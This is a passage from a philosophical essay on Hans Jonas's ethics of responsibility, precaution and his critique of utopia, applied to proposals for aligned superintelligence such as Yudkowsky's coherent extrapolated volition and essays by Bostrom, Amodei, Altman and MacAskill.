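The precautionary principle is closer to Jonas's rule. Governments have written it into environmental agreements, most famously the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Commentators often credit Jonas with laying its foundation, though he never used the German term for it, *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, argues that the two differ greatly. Under the precautionary principle,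 officials take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. The principle is also a legal tool that economists moderate by weighing costs, while Jonas was describing a moral obligation that costs do not cancel. On Bertrand's reading, it is enough for Jonas that the worst case is possible, and its probability is not decisive.

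Some later uses of Jonas therefore seem less faithful to him. Henriques uses the heuristics of fear to argue for delaying new technologies until society has enough data, which is close to the precautionary principle. If Bertrand is right about Jonas, there would never be enough data to end the delay for the most dangerous technologies.

Bertrand prefers Jonas's version because he finds the legal principle too weak for the stakes. The greater strictness of Jonas's version may not be an advantage, though. Officials can at least say what evidence would make them lift a provisional ban, and the people living under it can hold them to that.

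### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known attack on precaution. He argued that a strong precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries such risks. Banning a pesticide may leave people exposed to malaria. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Delaying a new medicine to make sure it is safe leaves patients to die of the disease. Sunstein thought people fail to see this because they look only at some of the risks, usually the vivid ones or those that come from something new.

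Applied to Jonas, the objection is that he told people how to choose between a bad forecast and a good one but not between two bad ones. The critic of a technology predicts disaster if people build it, and its advocate predicts disaster if they do not.

Sunstein's account of probability neglect is also awkward for the duty to be afraid. He described how people who vividly picture a terrible outcome stop asking how likely it is. Jonas wanted people to form such pictures and let themselves be frightened by them. He would have replied that when the victims are distant, people are not frightened enough on their behalf. That seems right for the slow ecological damage he had in mind, but it is less convincing for sudden catastrophes, which people already picture vividly from films.

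The main reply to Sunstein is that Jonas's strictest rule concerns only threats to humanity as a whole. Malaria, coal smoke and delayed medicines are serious, but no choice about them risks human extinction, so Jonas's principles allow people to weigh them in the ordinary way. The objection then applies only where more than one option carries a real danger of extinction. Sunstein himself accepted that a narrower principle against catastrophe makes sense when people face the worst dangers and cannot assign probabilities to them.

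The reply works well for the existence of humanity and less well for its essence. Critics have accused many inventions of damaging what makes people human. If every such accusation counted as a threat to the essence of man, Jonas's rule would again forbid a great deal, including things he did not want to forbid. Using the rule therefore requires a way to tell a real threat to the image of man from a change in habits. Jonas identified such a threat by the loss of freedom and of the capacity for responsibility, so the rule is only as clear as those terms.

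### How likely must a disaster be?

Even if the rule applies only to extinction, it needs a threshold for how plausible a threat must be. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without such an effect. If the rule covers any disaster that nobody can prove will not happen, this reply is not good enough and the collider should never have run. The same standard would let anyone oppose any project by describing a catastrophe that might follow from it, and let someone else oppose stopping the project by describing a catastrophe that might follow from that.

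Jonas's text supports two readings on this point. Dinneen quotes him as saying that knowledge of mere possibilities is "fully adequate" for finding ethical principles, though it cannot support a firm prediction. That would allow a stricter standard for decisions. But Jonas also contrasted his rule with that of Descartes, who treated whatever was doubtful as false in his search for certainty. For decisions about the gravest dangers, Jonas wanted people to treat what is doubtful but possible as certain. This supports Bertrand's reading, and it makes the rule rely too heavily on the word "possible".

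In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited precaution to cases where it is reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. He took three conditions for this from John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable information about probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. And the other options must have outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered on both sides must be realistic. He thought that climate change plausibly met these conditions.

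Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's objection because it does not apply to most decisions. It also gives a different result in the example. It does not forbid option A, because the probabilities are known and a future worth 100 may matter a great deal to people whose present is worth 1. If the probabilities were unknown and the present already went well enough that people cared little about improving it, his principle would require them to choose B.

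Jonas's position looks like Gardiner's, except that Jonas assumes the conditions are always met. He thought that reliable probabilities are never available for technology on the largest scale, that no improvement counts towards the basic duty, and that extinction is always unacceptable. Someone who agrees could reach his verdict from Gardiner's principle without his metaphysics, but would have to defend those claims case by case. The claim about gains is the hardest to defend. Comfortable people can easily say that they have enough, but a mother whose child has a disease that only a dangerous new technology could cure would not. Jonas could answer her only by appealing to the duty to ensure that humanity continues, which he had placed above happiness from the beginning.

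Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic still needs a test. The most promising test is whether there is a causal path from the action to the disaster that fits what scientists know and that they cannot rule out on good evidence. The black hole fails this test because the evidence from cosmic rays rules it out. Global warming passed it long before anyone could say how severe it would be. Jonas could have accepted the test, since he wanted his comparative futurology to draw on the best available science and thought that on questions about the limits of nature the philosopher has "nothing to say, only to listen". The test works less well for a technology with no precedent, where experts may disagree about whether a proposed causal path is real. Under Jonas's rule, such disagreement favours caution, provided that the danger is to humanity as a whole and people can refrain without running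 a danger of the same size.

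## Why did Jonas reject the Baconian programme and utopia?

Jonas wanted people to refuse the largest technological gambles and tried to explain why modern societies keep making them. His explanation starts with Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English statesman and philosopher who thought science should improve human life. In Bacon's unfinished story *New Atlantis*, one of the Fathers of Salomon's House, a research college, tells a visitor that the college aims at "the enlarging of the bounds of human empire". The printed text ends with a list of marvels Bacon hoped for, beginning with longer life, some return of youth and slower ageing.

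Jonas gave the name "Baconian programme" to this project of using knowledge to gain power over nature and using that power to improve human life. He objected to what the programme had become once it succeeded, not to the wish to relieve misery.

### The danger of success

*A Dimensão Utópica da Técnica Moderna* (Oliveira and Guimarães, 2016) explains that Jonas distinguished two kinds of success, economic and biological. Economic success means that industry makes more goods in less time for more people. Society then takes more material from nature and puts more waste back, which Jonas compared to a body's metabolism. Biological success means that more people survive and live longer, so this body grows.

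Jonas thought economic growth and population growth were worse together than either alone. A rich society can in principle choose to consume less, because much of its consumption is for the sake of happiness. But if its population outgrows its means, it loses that choice, because hungry people will exhaust a field to eat this year.

Events since 1979 have confirmed about half of this. The world's population has grown from some 4.4 billion to more than eight billion, but its annual growth rate has roughly halved, largely because people have fewer children as they become richer and better educated. Jonas did not foresee that prosperity would slow population growth. Nothing comparable has slowed consumption, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled over the same period.

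Jonas also thought that knowledge suffers as science grows. Each scientist masters a smaller part of the whole, so fewer people can see how separate projects combine. This matters because the harms he feared come mostly from projects combining.

*Utopismo e Antiutopismo, em Bloch e Jonas* (Valverde, 2020) quotes Jonas as conceding that the Baconian programme's capitalist execution had lacked the rationality and fairness it needed. But Jonas added that the programme's run of successes would have overpowered any society and driven it to excess. If he was right, changing ownership alone would not prevent that excess.

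### Three degrees of power

Jonas thought people had lost control of the power they had gained. *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (Rosół, 2020) reproduces the passage in which Jonas distinguished three degrees of power.

- Power of the first degree is the power people direct at a nature that seems inexhaustible.
- Power of the second degree appears when this power slips out of its users' hands and starts to dictate its own use. The supposed owner becomes "the compulsive executor of his capacity".
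- Power of the third degree is the power to limit a technological power that has begun to drive its owners, before nature itself calls a halt.

Synthetic fertiliser illustrates these degrees of power, though Jonas discussed it for other reasons. A farmer who spreads it to get a better harvest has power of the first degree. Roughly half of humanity now eats food grown with it, so nobody could simply stop making it, whatever it does to rivers and soils. The farmers and factories still do the work, but they no longer have a real choice. If governments managed to cut its use without causing famine, they would exercise power of the third degree.

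Jonas explained the compulsion to use new technology by comparing speech with breathing. Someone who can speak may stay silent, but someone who can breathe has to breathe, and he thought modern technical ability had become more like breathing. Once people open up a new possibility on a small scale, they feel pressed to apply it on a larger one, until they depend on it. *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* (Oliveira, 2025) quotes the comparison from a later book by Jonas.

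Rosół interprets the three degrees differently. In his reading, first-degree power is any living thing's ability to affect its surroundings, which even bacteria have. Second-degree power uses tools or structures, so ants, corals and dolphins share it with human beings. Third-degree power is the human ability to reflect on those tools. This scheme has some use, but it doesn't match the passage. Jonas's second degree is a recent misfortune, unrelated to animals' use of tools. His third degree requires people to impose a limit. Reflection alone isn't enough, since the leaders who ran the nuclear arms race often understood it well and still kept building warheads.

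Jonas was not a fatalist, although he described technology as a power that acts by itself. He would have had no reason to demand power of the third degree if he had thought it impossible. He therefore avoided the mistake Rosół finds in both enthusiasts and pessimists who treat technological change as inevitable, which is to excuse people from responsibility for it. But his language does exaggerate. Technology pushes people only through other people, who compete for profit or security and come to rely on what they have built. People sometimes change course, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although substitutes made that easier than it is in most cases.

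### Utopian drift

Jonas argued that this uncontrolled power leads to utopia even when nobody wants one. In his 1972 address he spoke of "the inherently 'utopian' drift of our actions" under modern technology. He meant that the effects of our actions build on one another until they settle questions that people once debated only in books about ideal societies, such as what the whole Earth should be like and what kind of creatures should live on it.

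His discussion of behaviour control shows how the drift works. Doctors give a drug or implant electrodes to relieve a mental patient's suffering, which nobody would oppose. The same treatment can also spare other people the inconvenience the patient causes. Those who run a crowded and unruly society will then be tempted to use it on people who aren't ill, and employers may want it to improve performance. Nobody sets out to build a society of managed people, and those who propose each step can give a decent reason for it.

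People are badly equipped to choose in such cases. The doctor faces an everyday question about one patient, but the answers add up to a decision about how far human beings should govern themselves. Jonas thought that everyday matters need only common prudence, while ultimate ones need wisdom. The distance between them had been healthy, in his view, and technology was closing it. He had argued in 1972 that modern science had eroded the basis for such wisdom. In a later passage that Oliveira quotes, he added that this "metaphysical neutralization" of the human being leaves people free to do whatever they want, but without any guide to what they ought to want.

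A fair objection is that people who decline a technology also make a choice with remote effects. Jonas's best answer is that restraint usually leaves more for later generations to decide. He wrote that people should keep open "the horizon of possibilities" that comes with the existence of the species, and should not promote one particular image of man. A generation that refrains from redesigning its descendants mostly leaves that choice to them. But this answer works only where holding back is possible. Where people already depend on a technology, giving it up may close off as many possibilities as keeping it.

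Jonas doubted that democracies could supply the missing restraint, since their governments answer to people alive now. "The non-existent has no lobby," he said in 1972. He later asked in his book whether communist states would do better.

### Why Marx and Bloch?

In theory, communism seemed to Jonas to have real advantages. The Claremont Review of Books lists three: an economy planned around needs, a government strong enough to impose unpopular measures, and a morality that valued sacrifice. He also thought that Marxism was the only existing programme that could seriously claim to derive its rules for the present from a future goal. In practice, communist governments competed with capitalist ones over production. Jonas concluded that Marxism was as much an heir of Bacon as capitalism was, and that it aimed to carry out Bacon's programme more efficiently. Marxists would free technology from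 private ownership and use it for everyone's benefit, without asking whether it needed a limit.

Jonas's main opponent was Ernst Bloch (1885–1977), a German Marxist who wrote most of *The Principle of Hope* in exile in the United States and published it between 1954 and 1959. Jonas's German title, which means "the principle of responsibility", is a reply to Bloch's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ernst Bloch*, Bloch saw the world as unfinished and hope as a drive towards possibilities that already exist in it. He called his ideal "concrete utopia", meaning a utopia that grows out of real tendencies and is more than a wish.

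Valverde, who defends Bloch, considers these chapters the weakest part of Jonas's book. He says Jonas confuses Marxism with Soviet communism, and that Marxists wanted to abolish private property, classes and the state, not to outdo capitalism. He adds that Western countries adopted Bacon's science long before the Soviet Union existed, and that Friedrich Engels described the damage machines did to workers as early as the 1840s.

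Valverde's charge of confusion is largely fair. Jonas treated Marx's theory, Bloch's philosophy and the conduct of governments as one thing, although the East German authorities isolated Bloch and he eventually left for the West. But the rest of Valverde's case does less damage to Jonas's argument. Jonas agreed that capitalist countries were also heirs of Bacon. Engels mainly objected to what employers' control of machines did to workers, which fits Jonas's claim that Marxists wanted to liberate technology, not restrain it. Abolishing classes also doesn't determine how much a society will consume, and Marx himself expected wealth to flow more abundantly in a classless one.

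Boyer (2014), in *The Ethics of Hans Jonas against (Marxist) Utopia*, finds Jonas's critique problematic because it seems to rest on Heidegger's concept of technology, even though Jonas's own philosophy centres on life. Heidegger's concept may explain the tone of some passages, but Jonas's arguments about abundance and leisure don't depend on it.

Jonas gave a reason to care about his critique of utopia that does not depend on the Soviet Union's survival. In a passage that Valverde places at the head of his essay, Jonas admitted that the critique would have been far too long if Marxism mattered only for itself. He thought Marxism made explicit, in an extreme form, where technology was already pushing the whole world in the name of progress.

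### Abundance and the limits of the Earth

Marxist utopia promised to end scarcity, so Jonas asked whether the Earth could provide for everyone at the level of the rich countries. He named four limits.

1. Food: a growing population needs more chemical fertiliser, which pollutes water, while irrigation and ploughing bring salt into the soil and wash it away.
2. Raw materials: miners use up the deposits near the surface, and reaching the deeper ones takes a great deal of energy.
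3. Energy: fossil fuels will run out and meanwhile warm the planet, and Jonas thought that renewable sources could not meet even a third of modern demand.
4. Heat: all the energy people use ends up as heat, and no invention can get around that.

Jonas was early to take global warming seriously in a work of ethics, and the damage he described to soils and water is real. But with enough clean energy, people can recycle materials and mine deeper deposits, so much of his argument depends on energy and heat. He underestimated renewable energy. Sunlight delivers thousands of times more energy to the Earth than people use, and the cost of collecting it has fallen steeply since his death.

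The heat limit is harder to escape, but it is far off. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, or roughly 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap around 3 watts per square metre. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, its waste heat would reach that level in about 220 years, so Jonas was right that such growth cannot continue indefinitely. But ten billion people using 5 kilowatts each, about what a western European uses, would add only 0.1 watts per square metre. *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism* (Suárez Muller, 2023) reports that Jonas thought even a sustainable economy would eventually face the problem, but this is mostly wrong for solar and wind power, because the sunlight they draw on would have warmed the Earth anyway.

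This argument therefore works against endless growth and against rapid growth that runs on coal and oil. It does not show that a stable population could never live in comfort. Jonas himself noted that the catastrophe would not happen if human numbers were "sufficiently low or lowered", though he feared that fanatics would use "monstrous measures" to lower them. If a smaller humanity could live in abundance, physics alone cannot refute utopia, so Jonas had to show that something would be wrong with that life itself.

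### A life of hobbies

Bloch expected machines to make most human labour unnecessary. A few people would still work, and everyone else would be free to attend to what he considered the truly human needs. Their leisure would be active, and hobbies, once a way of passing time after work, would become their vocations.

Jonas thought people would lose a great deal if hobbies replaced work. A hobby that becomes a duty loses the spontaneity that made it a hobby. People would also lose freedom, because the authorities would have to supervise how everyone spent the day. Worst of all, their activity would lose its reality. Marx and Engels had imagined a society in which a person could hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon without becoming a hunter or a fisherman. If machines already supply all the fish anyone wants, it makes no difference whether the afternoon fisherman catches any. Jonas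 wrote that no ideology could hide from such people "the dismal truth that what they are doing does not really matter". They could do it badly or put it off, and the only harm would be to their reputation. He believed they would lose their dignity along with the reality of their work.

Behind Jonas's rejection of utopia is a deeper disagreement with Bloch about freedom. Bloch followed Marx in thinking that the realm of freedom begins where necessity ends. Jonas answered that there is no realm of freedom outside the realm of necessity. He drew this from his philosophy of biology, in which an organism's freedom and its needs are inseparable. On this view, people become free by dealing with demands they did not choose, and removing those demands would leave them nothing on which to exercise their freedom.

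One weakness of Jonas's argument is that people would lose spontaneity and freedom only if the state made hobbies compulsory, and a utopia could leave them alone. Valverde recalls that philosophers had dreamed of leisure since antiquity, and suspects that Jonas disliked the idea of sharing it with everyone. The suspicion is unkind, but it raises the good question of why leisure would ruin a bus driver if it was good for Aristotle's free citizen. Jonas could reply that the citizen also had a city to govern and defend, where his mistakes had consequences. That is a good reply, and it implies that Bloch's utopia is missing real consequences, which need not come from a job.

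People in Bloch's utopia would not have jobs, but they would still have children who depend on them, friends who fall ill and neighbours with whom they have to make decisions. Jonas thought the clearest case of responsibility was a newborn child, and a society without drudgery would still have newborns. So his argument as it stands fails against Bloch. A narrower version survives, which is that a life in which nothing depends on what one does lacks something important, however pleasant it is. This would be a much stronger objection to a society in which machines also raised the children and ran the government, as an aligned superintelligence might be able to do.

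### Is humanity "not yet" human?

Jonas thought the fundamental error of utopia was a mistake about history. Bloch summed up his philosophy in the formula "S is not yet P", where S is a thing and P is its essence. He thought that the world, including humanity, was still searching for its essence. Marx had written in 1859 that the prehistory of human society would end with capitalism, which implies that its real history had not yet begun.

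Jonas replied that "genuine man is always already there". In his view, people throughout history have shown what human beings are, in their greatness and wretchedness, their justice and guilt. Future people will always be new and different because they are free, but they will never be more genuine. He thought we can say only in retrospect what humanity had not yet been at an earlier time, because nobody knows in advance what free beings will become.

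Jonas thought this error was dangerous for two reasons. First, if everyone so far is a rough draft, the present becomes mere preparation for the future, and it gets easier to justify sacrificing living people to those who will come after the revolution. Second, anyone who can act well can also act badly, so a humanity that could no longer go wrong would have lost its freedom, and with it the capacity for responsibility. He thought the only human being free of all ambiguity would be a "flattened, behaviorally conditioned homunculus", a little artificial man made by psychological engineers, and he counted this among the things people had reason to fear.

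Bloch's defenders can say that he never promised a finished paradise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the future was radically uncertain and that any hope could be disappointed. He also thought some longing would remain even when a dream came true. Jonas should have acknowledged this, but Bloch still placed the human essence in the future. If people have yet to find out what they are, then the dead never lived a fully human life, however uncertain it is that anyone ever will.

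Some of Jonas's own remarks fit his position badly. Discussing a line from Bertolt Brecht's *Threepenny Opera* that food comes first and morals afterwards, he agreed that starvation keeps people in a condition where morality has hardly begun. He said the line therefore implied a moral duty for others to help them out of it. But if hunger can hold people back in this way, millions have in some sense not yet been able to live as full moral agents, and better conditions would let them.

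The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes individuals from the species. Hunger can stop a person from exercising abilities that human beings have always had, and feeding her gives her what others already enjoy. The utopians Jonas attacked expect a type of human being that has never existed. His argument that genuine human beings already exist is the soundest of his three against utopia, because it does not depend on energy supplies or on what people do with their free time. But it counts only against those who want a new kind of human being, and many who call themselves utopians want only to end poverty or oppression.

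### What Jonas kept

Jonas did not oppose improvement. He acknowledged that civilisation makes progress, but insisted that each gain brings the loss of something valuable. He left the closing pages of the German edition out of the English one, but Oliveira translates them. In those pages, Jonas named humanity's prosperity as the true goal, provided that human beings kept their integrity. He warned people against postponing that goal out of fear or ruining it through the means they choose out of hope. He also wrote that hope is a condition of all action, since anyone who acts expects to achieve something.

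Unlike Bloch, Jonas thought that improvement has no final state. A government that ends a famine has done something good and complete in itself, and it doesn't need a theory of where history is heading. Jonas wanted people to combine respect for what human beings have been with fear of what they might become. He concluded that guarding that inheritance is not a utopian goal, but not a very humble one either. Every generation has to do this, since no arrangement would make it unnecessary.

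Suárez Müller thinks this gives politics too little to aim at. He argues for "real utopianism", the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's term for workable alternatives to existing institutions. He says Jonas rejected utopia because he associated it with totalitarian rule and with exploiting nature for human benefit alone, but that utopia need not involve either. His example is Ernest Callenbach's novel *Ecotopia* (1975), in which part of the American Northwest becomes an independent ecological state. Its citizens live simply, work in small cooperatives that they own, recycle their materials, and run everything on sun, wind and biological fuels. They rely on education and persuasion more than on law. Suárez Müller says that Jonas could have known the book and that it meets Jonas's demands.

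It probably does meet most of them, but then it is hardly a utopia in Jonas's sense. Callenbach's citizens have changed their economy and habits, but nothing suggests that they regard earlier human beings as provisional. Jonas himself called for more modest consumption. The two disagree less about the goal than about whether to call it utopia. Suárez Müller's point about vision is more important, because people who know only what they fear may agree to stop something and still have no idea what to build in its place. But Suárez Müller goes too far when he says that Jonas's responsibility guides only individuals, since Jonas said in 1972 that his imperative was meant for public policy. Jonas lacked an account of the institutions that would carry it out.

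Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who based ethics on what people must accept when they argue with one another, raised a harder objection. In the title of a 1986 essay, he asked whether responsibility was now only a principle of preservation and self-limitation, or still one of liberation and of making humanity real. Apel thought that preservation and progress could not be separated, because the dignity that people are supposed to preserve does not yet exist for everyone. He also saw a gap in Jonas's imperative. If the rich countries survived the ecological crisis by saving themselves and letting the poor ones starve, genuine human life would continue, so the imperative as Jonas worded it would not forbid this.

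Jonas would have been appalled by such a policy, and he said that the old duties of justice and charity still hold. But he took those duties from earlier ethics and did not derive them from his imperative. He also limited them to people's everyday dealings with one another, so it is unclear how they would bind a rich country to a poor one on the other side of the world. Apel is right that preserving humanity is not enough and that people also need a principle of justice on the same scale.

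But one can accept this without accepting Bloch's "not yet". Apel objects that institutions have failed to respect a dignity that people already have. Slavery was wrong because the slaves were as fully human as their owners, not because a better kind of human being was still to come. Someone who thinks nobody has yet been fully human will find it harder to say exactly what the slave owner violated.

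## Which plans for aligned superintelligence are utopian in Jonas's sense?

Jonas aimed his critique of utopia at Bloch and at the drift of modern technology, and he left no list of criteria for recognising a utopia. The four tests below apply his critique to plans for aligned superintelligence, but they are an inference from his arguments.

1. Is the change total and hard to reverse? Jonas worried most about changes that reach everyone and that later generations cannot undo.
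2. Does the plan treat present humanity as provisional? Jonas found this mistake in Bloch's formula "S is not yet P".
3. Does it need knowledge of the ultimate good? Jonas thought people lacked the wisdom to remake the human condition.
4. Does it promise release from necessity? He held that people become free by dealing with demands they did not choose.

Two of the tests, totality and provisional humanity, come from Jonas's definition of utopia, so a plan that meets both is utopian in his sense. The other two explain why he expected such plans to go wrong. Scale alone does not make a plan utopian. Doctors eradicated smallpox everywhere and for good, but they did not think the people who had lived with it were unfinished human beings.

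### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for what an aligned superintelligence should aim at. It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. Giving him box A would do what he asked but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

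Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to work out what humankind as a whole wants by modeling people's minds and estimating what they would wish for under four conditions.

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really hates him, and also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified, so the killing is not part of his volition.
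- They had grown up farther together, so that the AI takes account of how people influence one another.

The AI would then look for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree. A strong and settled preference held by a tenth of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would trust a wish less if it was hard to predict, contradicted itself, or could not be understood by the present person. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot grasp. That would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would be a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and safely.

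Once the AI has an approximation of what humanity wants, that volition can replace the initial procedure with another AI, a constitution or nothing. Yudkowsky guesses that it would choose a few background rules for the world, simple enough for everyone to learn, and would not manage individual lives. Before the launch, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it, and at some point they set it "irrevocably in motion".

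That last step makes the change total and hard to reverse. The AI can rewrite itself, so later arrangements could still change, but the programmers could not undo the handover.

Yudkowsky is more modest than most planners about the ultimate good. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he ridiculed people who want to build a few great moral principles into a machine. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* repeats that the makers of a friendly AI do not directly give it their personal values. But the AI still has to be right about what billions of people would want under conditions nobody has ever met, and hardly anyone could check its answer. The plan moves the need for wisdom from the programmers to the machine, though not entirely, since, as Yudkowsky admits, their choice of method would shape the result.

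It is harder to say whether the plan treats present humanity as provisional. Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", which is what people are, from the "humane", which is what they wish they were, and wants the AI to serve the second. He expects people to govern by direct vote only when they have grown up enough to handle it. Until then, the AI may set aside a decision that their future selves would regret. This somewhat resembles Bloch's "not yet". Still, the standard comes from people now alive, and he does not propose to sacrifice them to anyone. Wanting to be a better person is also an old wish, and not a utopian one. Jonas would most likely have objected to giving adults the standing of minors until a machine judged them mature.

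Yudkowsky also raises a difficulty for the heuristics of fear. He says that any future, however good, is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists among them might be glad that slavery had ended, yet most would recoil from interracial marriage. He therefore doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. If good futures horrify people as much as bad ones do, we cannot use horror to distinguish between them.

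Jonas's best answer is that recoil was always only a first step, and that people must then ask whether the thing they recoil from takes away freedom or the capacity for responsibility. Interracial marriage takes away neither, but another of Yudkowsky's examples, a future in which everyone's mind is transferred to a computer whether they like it or not, plainly takes away freedom. Without this question, a Last Judge would have little to go on except disgust.

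The plan promises a partial release from necessity. Yudkowsky would like people not to have to age and die. But he wants the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid", not to do humanity's work for it, and he considers the possibility of people affecting one another without consent a deep part of human existence.

### Four visions of the future

Yudkowsky tried to avoid describing the world his AI would create. Others have described the worlds they hope for, and these differ more than readers might expect from the word "utopian".

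*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is a letter from the reader's possible future self, asking to come into existence. It describes a future that people reach through three transformations: they defeat disease and ageing and eventually move their minds to more durable media, they expand their intelligence beyond that of any human genius, and they raise their well-being far above anything people now feel. The letter is not a plan for building AI, and it gives no blueprint or timetable.

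Of these texts, the letter is closest to what Jonas attacked in Bloch. The writer urges readers "to become fully what you now are only in hope and potential", which is almost a translation of "S is not yet P". He says a single drop of the joy in Utopia would be enough to "justify and set right a human life", which makes sense only if an ordinary life needs justifying. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay against longtermism, objects to this way of thinking about humanity's potential. It asks when, if enhancement never ends, people stop being a means to enhancement and start to live in the moment it promises.

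Bostrom has a partial defence. The letter invites living people to become the new kind of being themselves, so it does not ask one generation to die for another. He also writes that the change can be as gradual as growing up, and warns that the pursuit of utopia may bring out the worst in people. These points are about how people reach utopia. Jonas also objected to utopia itself, and Bostrom wants to remove most of the needs and limits that Jonas thought freedom depended on. In his later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considered what purpose people would have in a "solved world".

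In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what could go right in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run in millions of copies. He predicts that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into those years. He expects them to make most cancers rare, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. He also hopes they would help poor countries' economies grow by as much as 20 per cent a year, which he calls a dream scenario. He says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

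Amodei mostly wants to relieve suffering that people already have, so he does not treat present humanity as provisional. His essay is closer to Bacon, who also hoped for longer life, than to Bloch. But within a few paragraphs Amodei moves from treatment to improvement, the step Jonas feared. After discussing mental illness, he turns to people who are quick to anger or often drowsy, and then to making extraordinary moments a larger part of everyone's life.

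The essay is also less open-ended than it looks. Amodei calls it a problem that some people may opt out of AI's benefits. He thinks coercing them would be wrong, but he expects their resistance to fade and suggests that AI could help persuade them. *Humanism and Transhumanism*, published in *The New Atlantis*, explains how people could lose the choice without coercion. Once enhanced people set the standard, everyone else has to keep up or lose their place in society. Amodei also hopes that democracies will use their lead in AI to bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting victory for their form of government, though he does not think this is assured. Most people have better reasons to want a cure for cancer than to want any political settlement, even a good one, to last forever.

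In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become so abundant in the 2030s that, with good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He also expects that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that many will choose to live much as before. He proposes that developers first solve alignment, so that AI systems act on "what we collectively really want" over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misalignment is the social media feed, which satisfies users' wish to keep scrolling but works against what they want from life.

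Altman's phrase "really want" raises the same problem Yudkowsky faced, which is that someone has to decide which of people's wishes are the real ones. Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for this, but Altman leaves it to a public conversation about what collective alignment means. He hopes that conversation will start soon, although he says the takeoff has already begun.

Altman does not regard earlier people as unfinished, and he expects people to keep finding jobs. He says a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were games, and that future jobs may look just as fake to us but still satisfy the people who do them. Jonas would have disputed the comparison, because a present-day nurse or bus driver can still fail someone who depends on them. Altman takes for granted that the same will be true of jobs in a world with superintelligence.

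Altman's post most resembles Jonas's account in the pace of change it describes. Altman reassures readers that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and that wonders soon become routine and then expected. Jonas described utopian drift in nearly the same way and thought it was the danger. An essay in The New Atlantis makes the same point about the Baconian project, which it calls the most successful of the utopias that tried to engineer society, partly because its followers looked only to the next step. The essay concludes that gradual change is more worrying, because people find it almost impossible to stop when each step offers more comfort. This is too strong as a general rule, since slow change also gives people time to notice harm, but it does show why Altman's gradualism cannot by itself answer Jonas.

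According to Fortune (2026), Altman said in July 2026 that he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about "what is the next thing" after superintelligent AI. One remark is weak evidence, but it fits Jonas's picture of people for whom technology has no stopping point better than it fits Bloch's hope of reaching a final goal.

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) have the most demanding aim. MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and would achieve only a tenth of what it could if it survived. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. MacAskill argues that the best futures are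 a narrow target, because even a rich, free and happy civilisation could miss most of the possible value through one moral mistake, for example about how to treat digital minds, much as earlier societies were mistaken about slavery.

Jonas ranked these things in the opposite order, because gains beyond a life that remains genuine do not count towards his imperative. MacAskill's aim also depends more than any other on knowledge of the ultimate good, because a small error about value could mean losing nearly everything. He knows this, does not claim to have that knowledge, and concludes that people should avoid locking in any values too early, including his own.

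### Modest aims

Alignment does not have to be utopian in Jonas's sense. Many researchers want systems that only do particular tasks and that people can correct or shut down without resistance, a property they call corrigibility. A laboratory might have such a system design a vaccine, then check the design and turn the system off. The system's makers need to know what a vaccine is for and which side effects are unacceptable, but not what the ultimate good is. If the vaccine fails, people can withdraw it. This aim does not imply that present humanity is provisional or that necessity will end.

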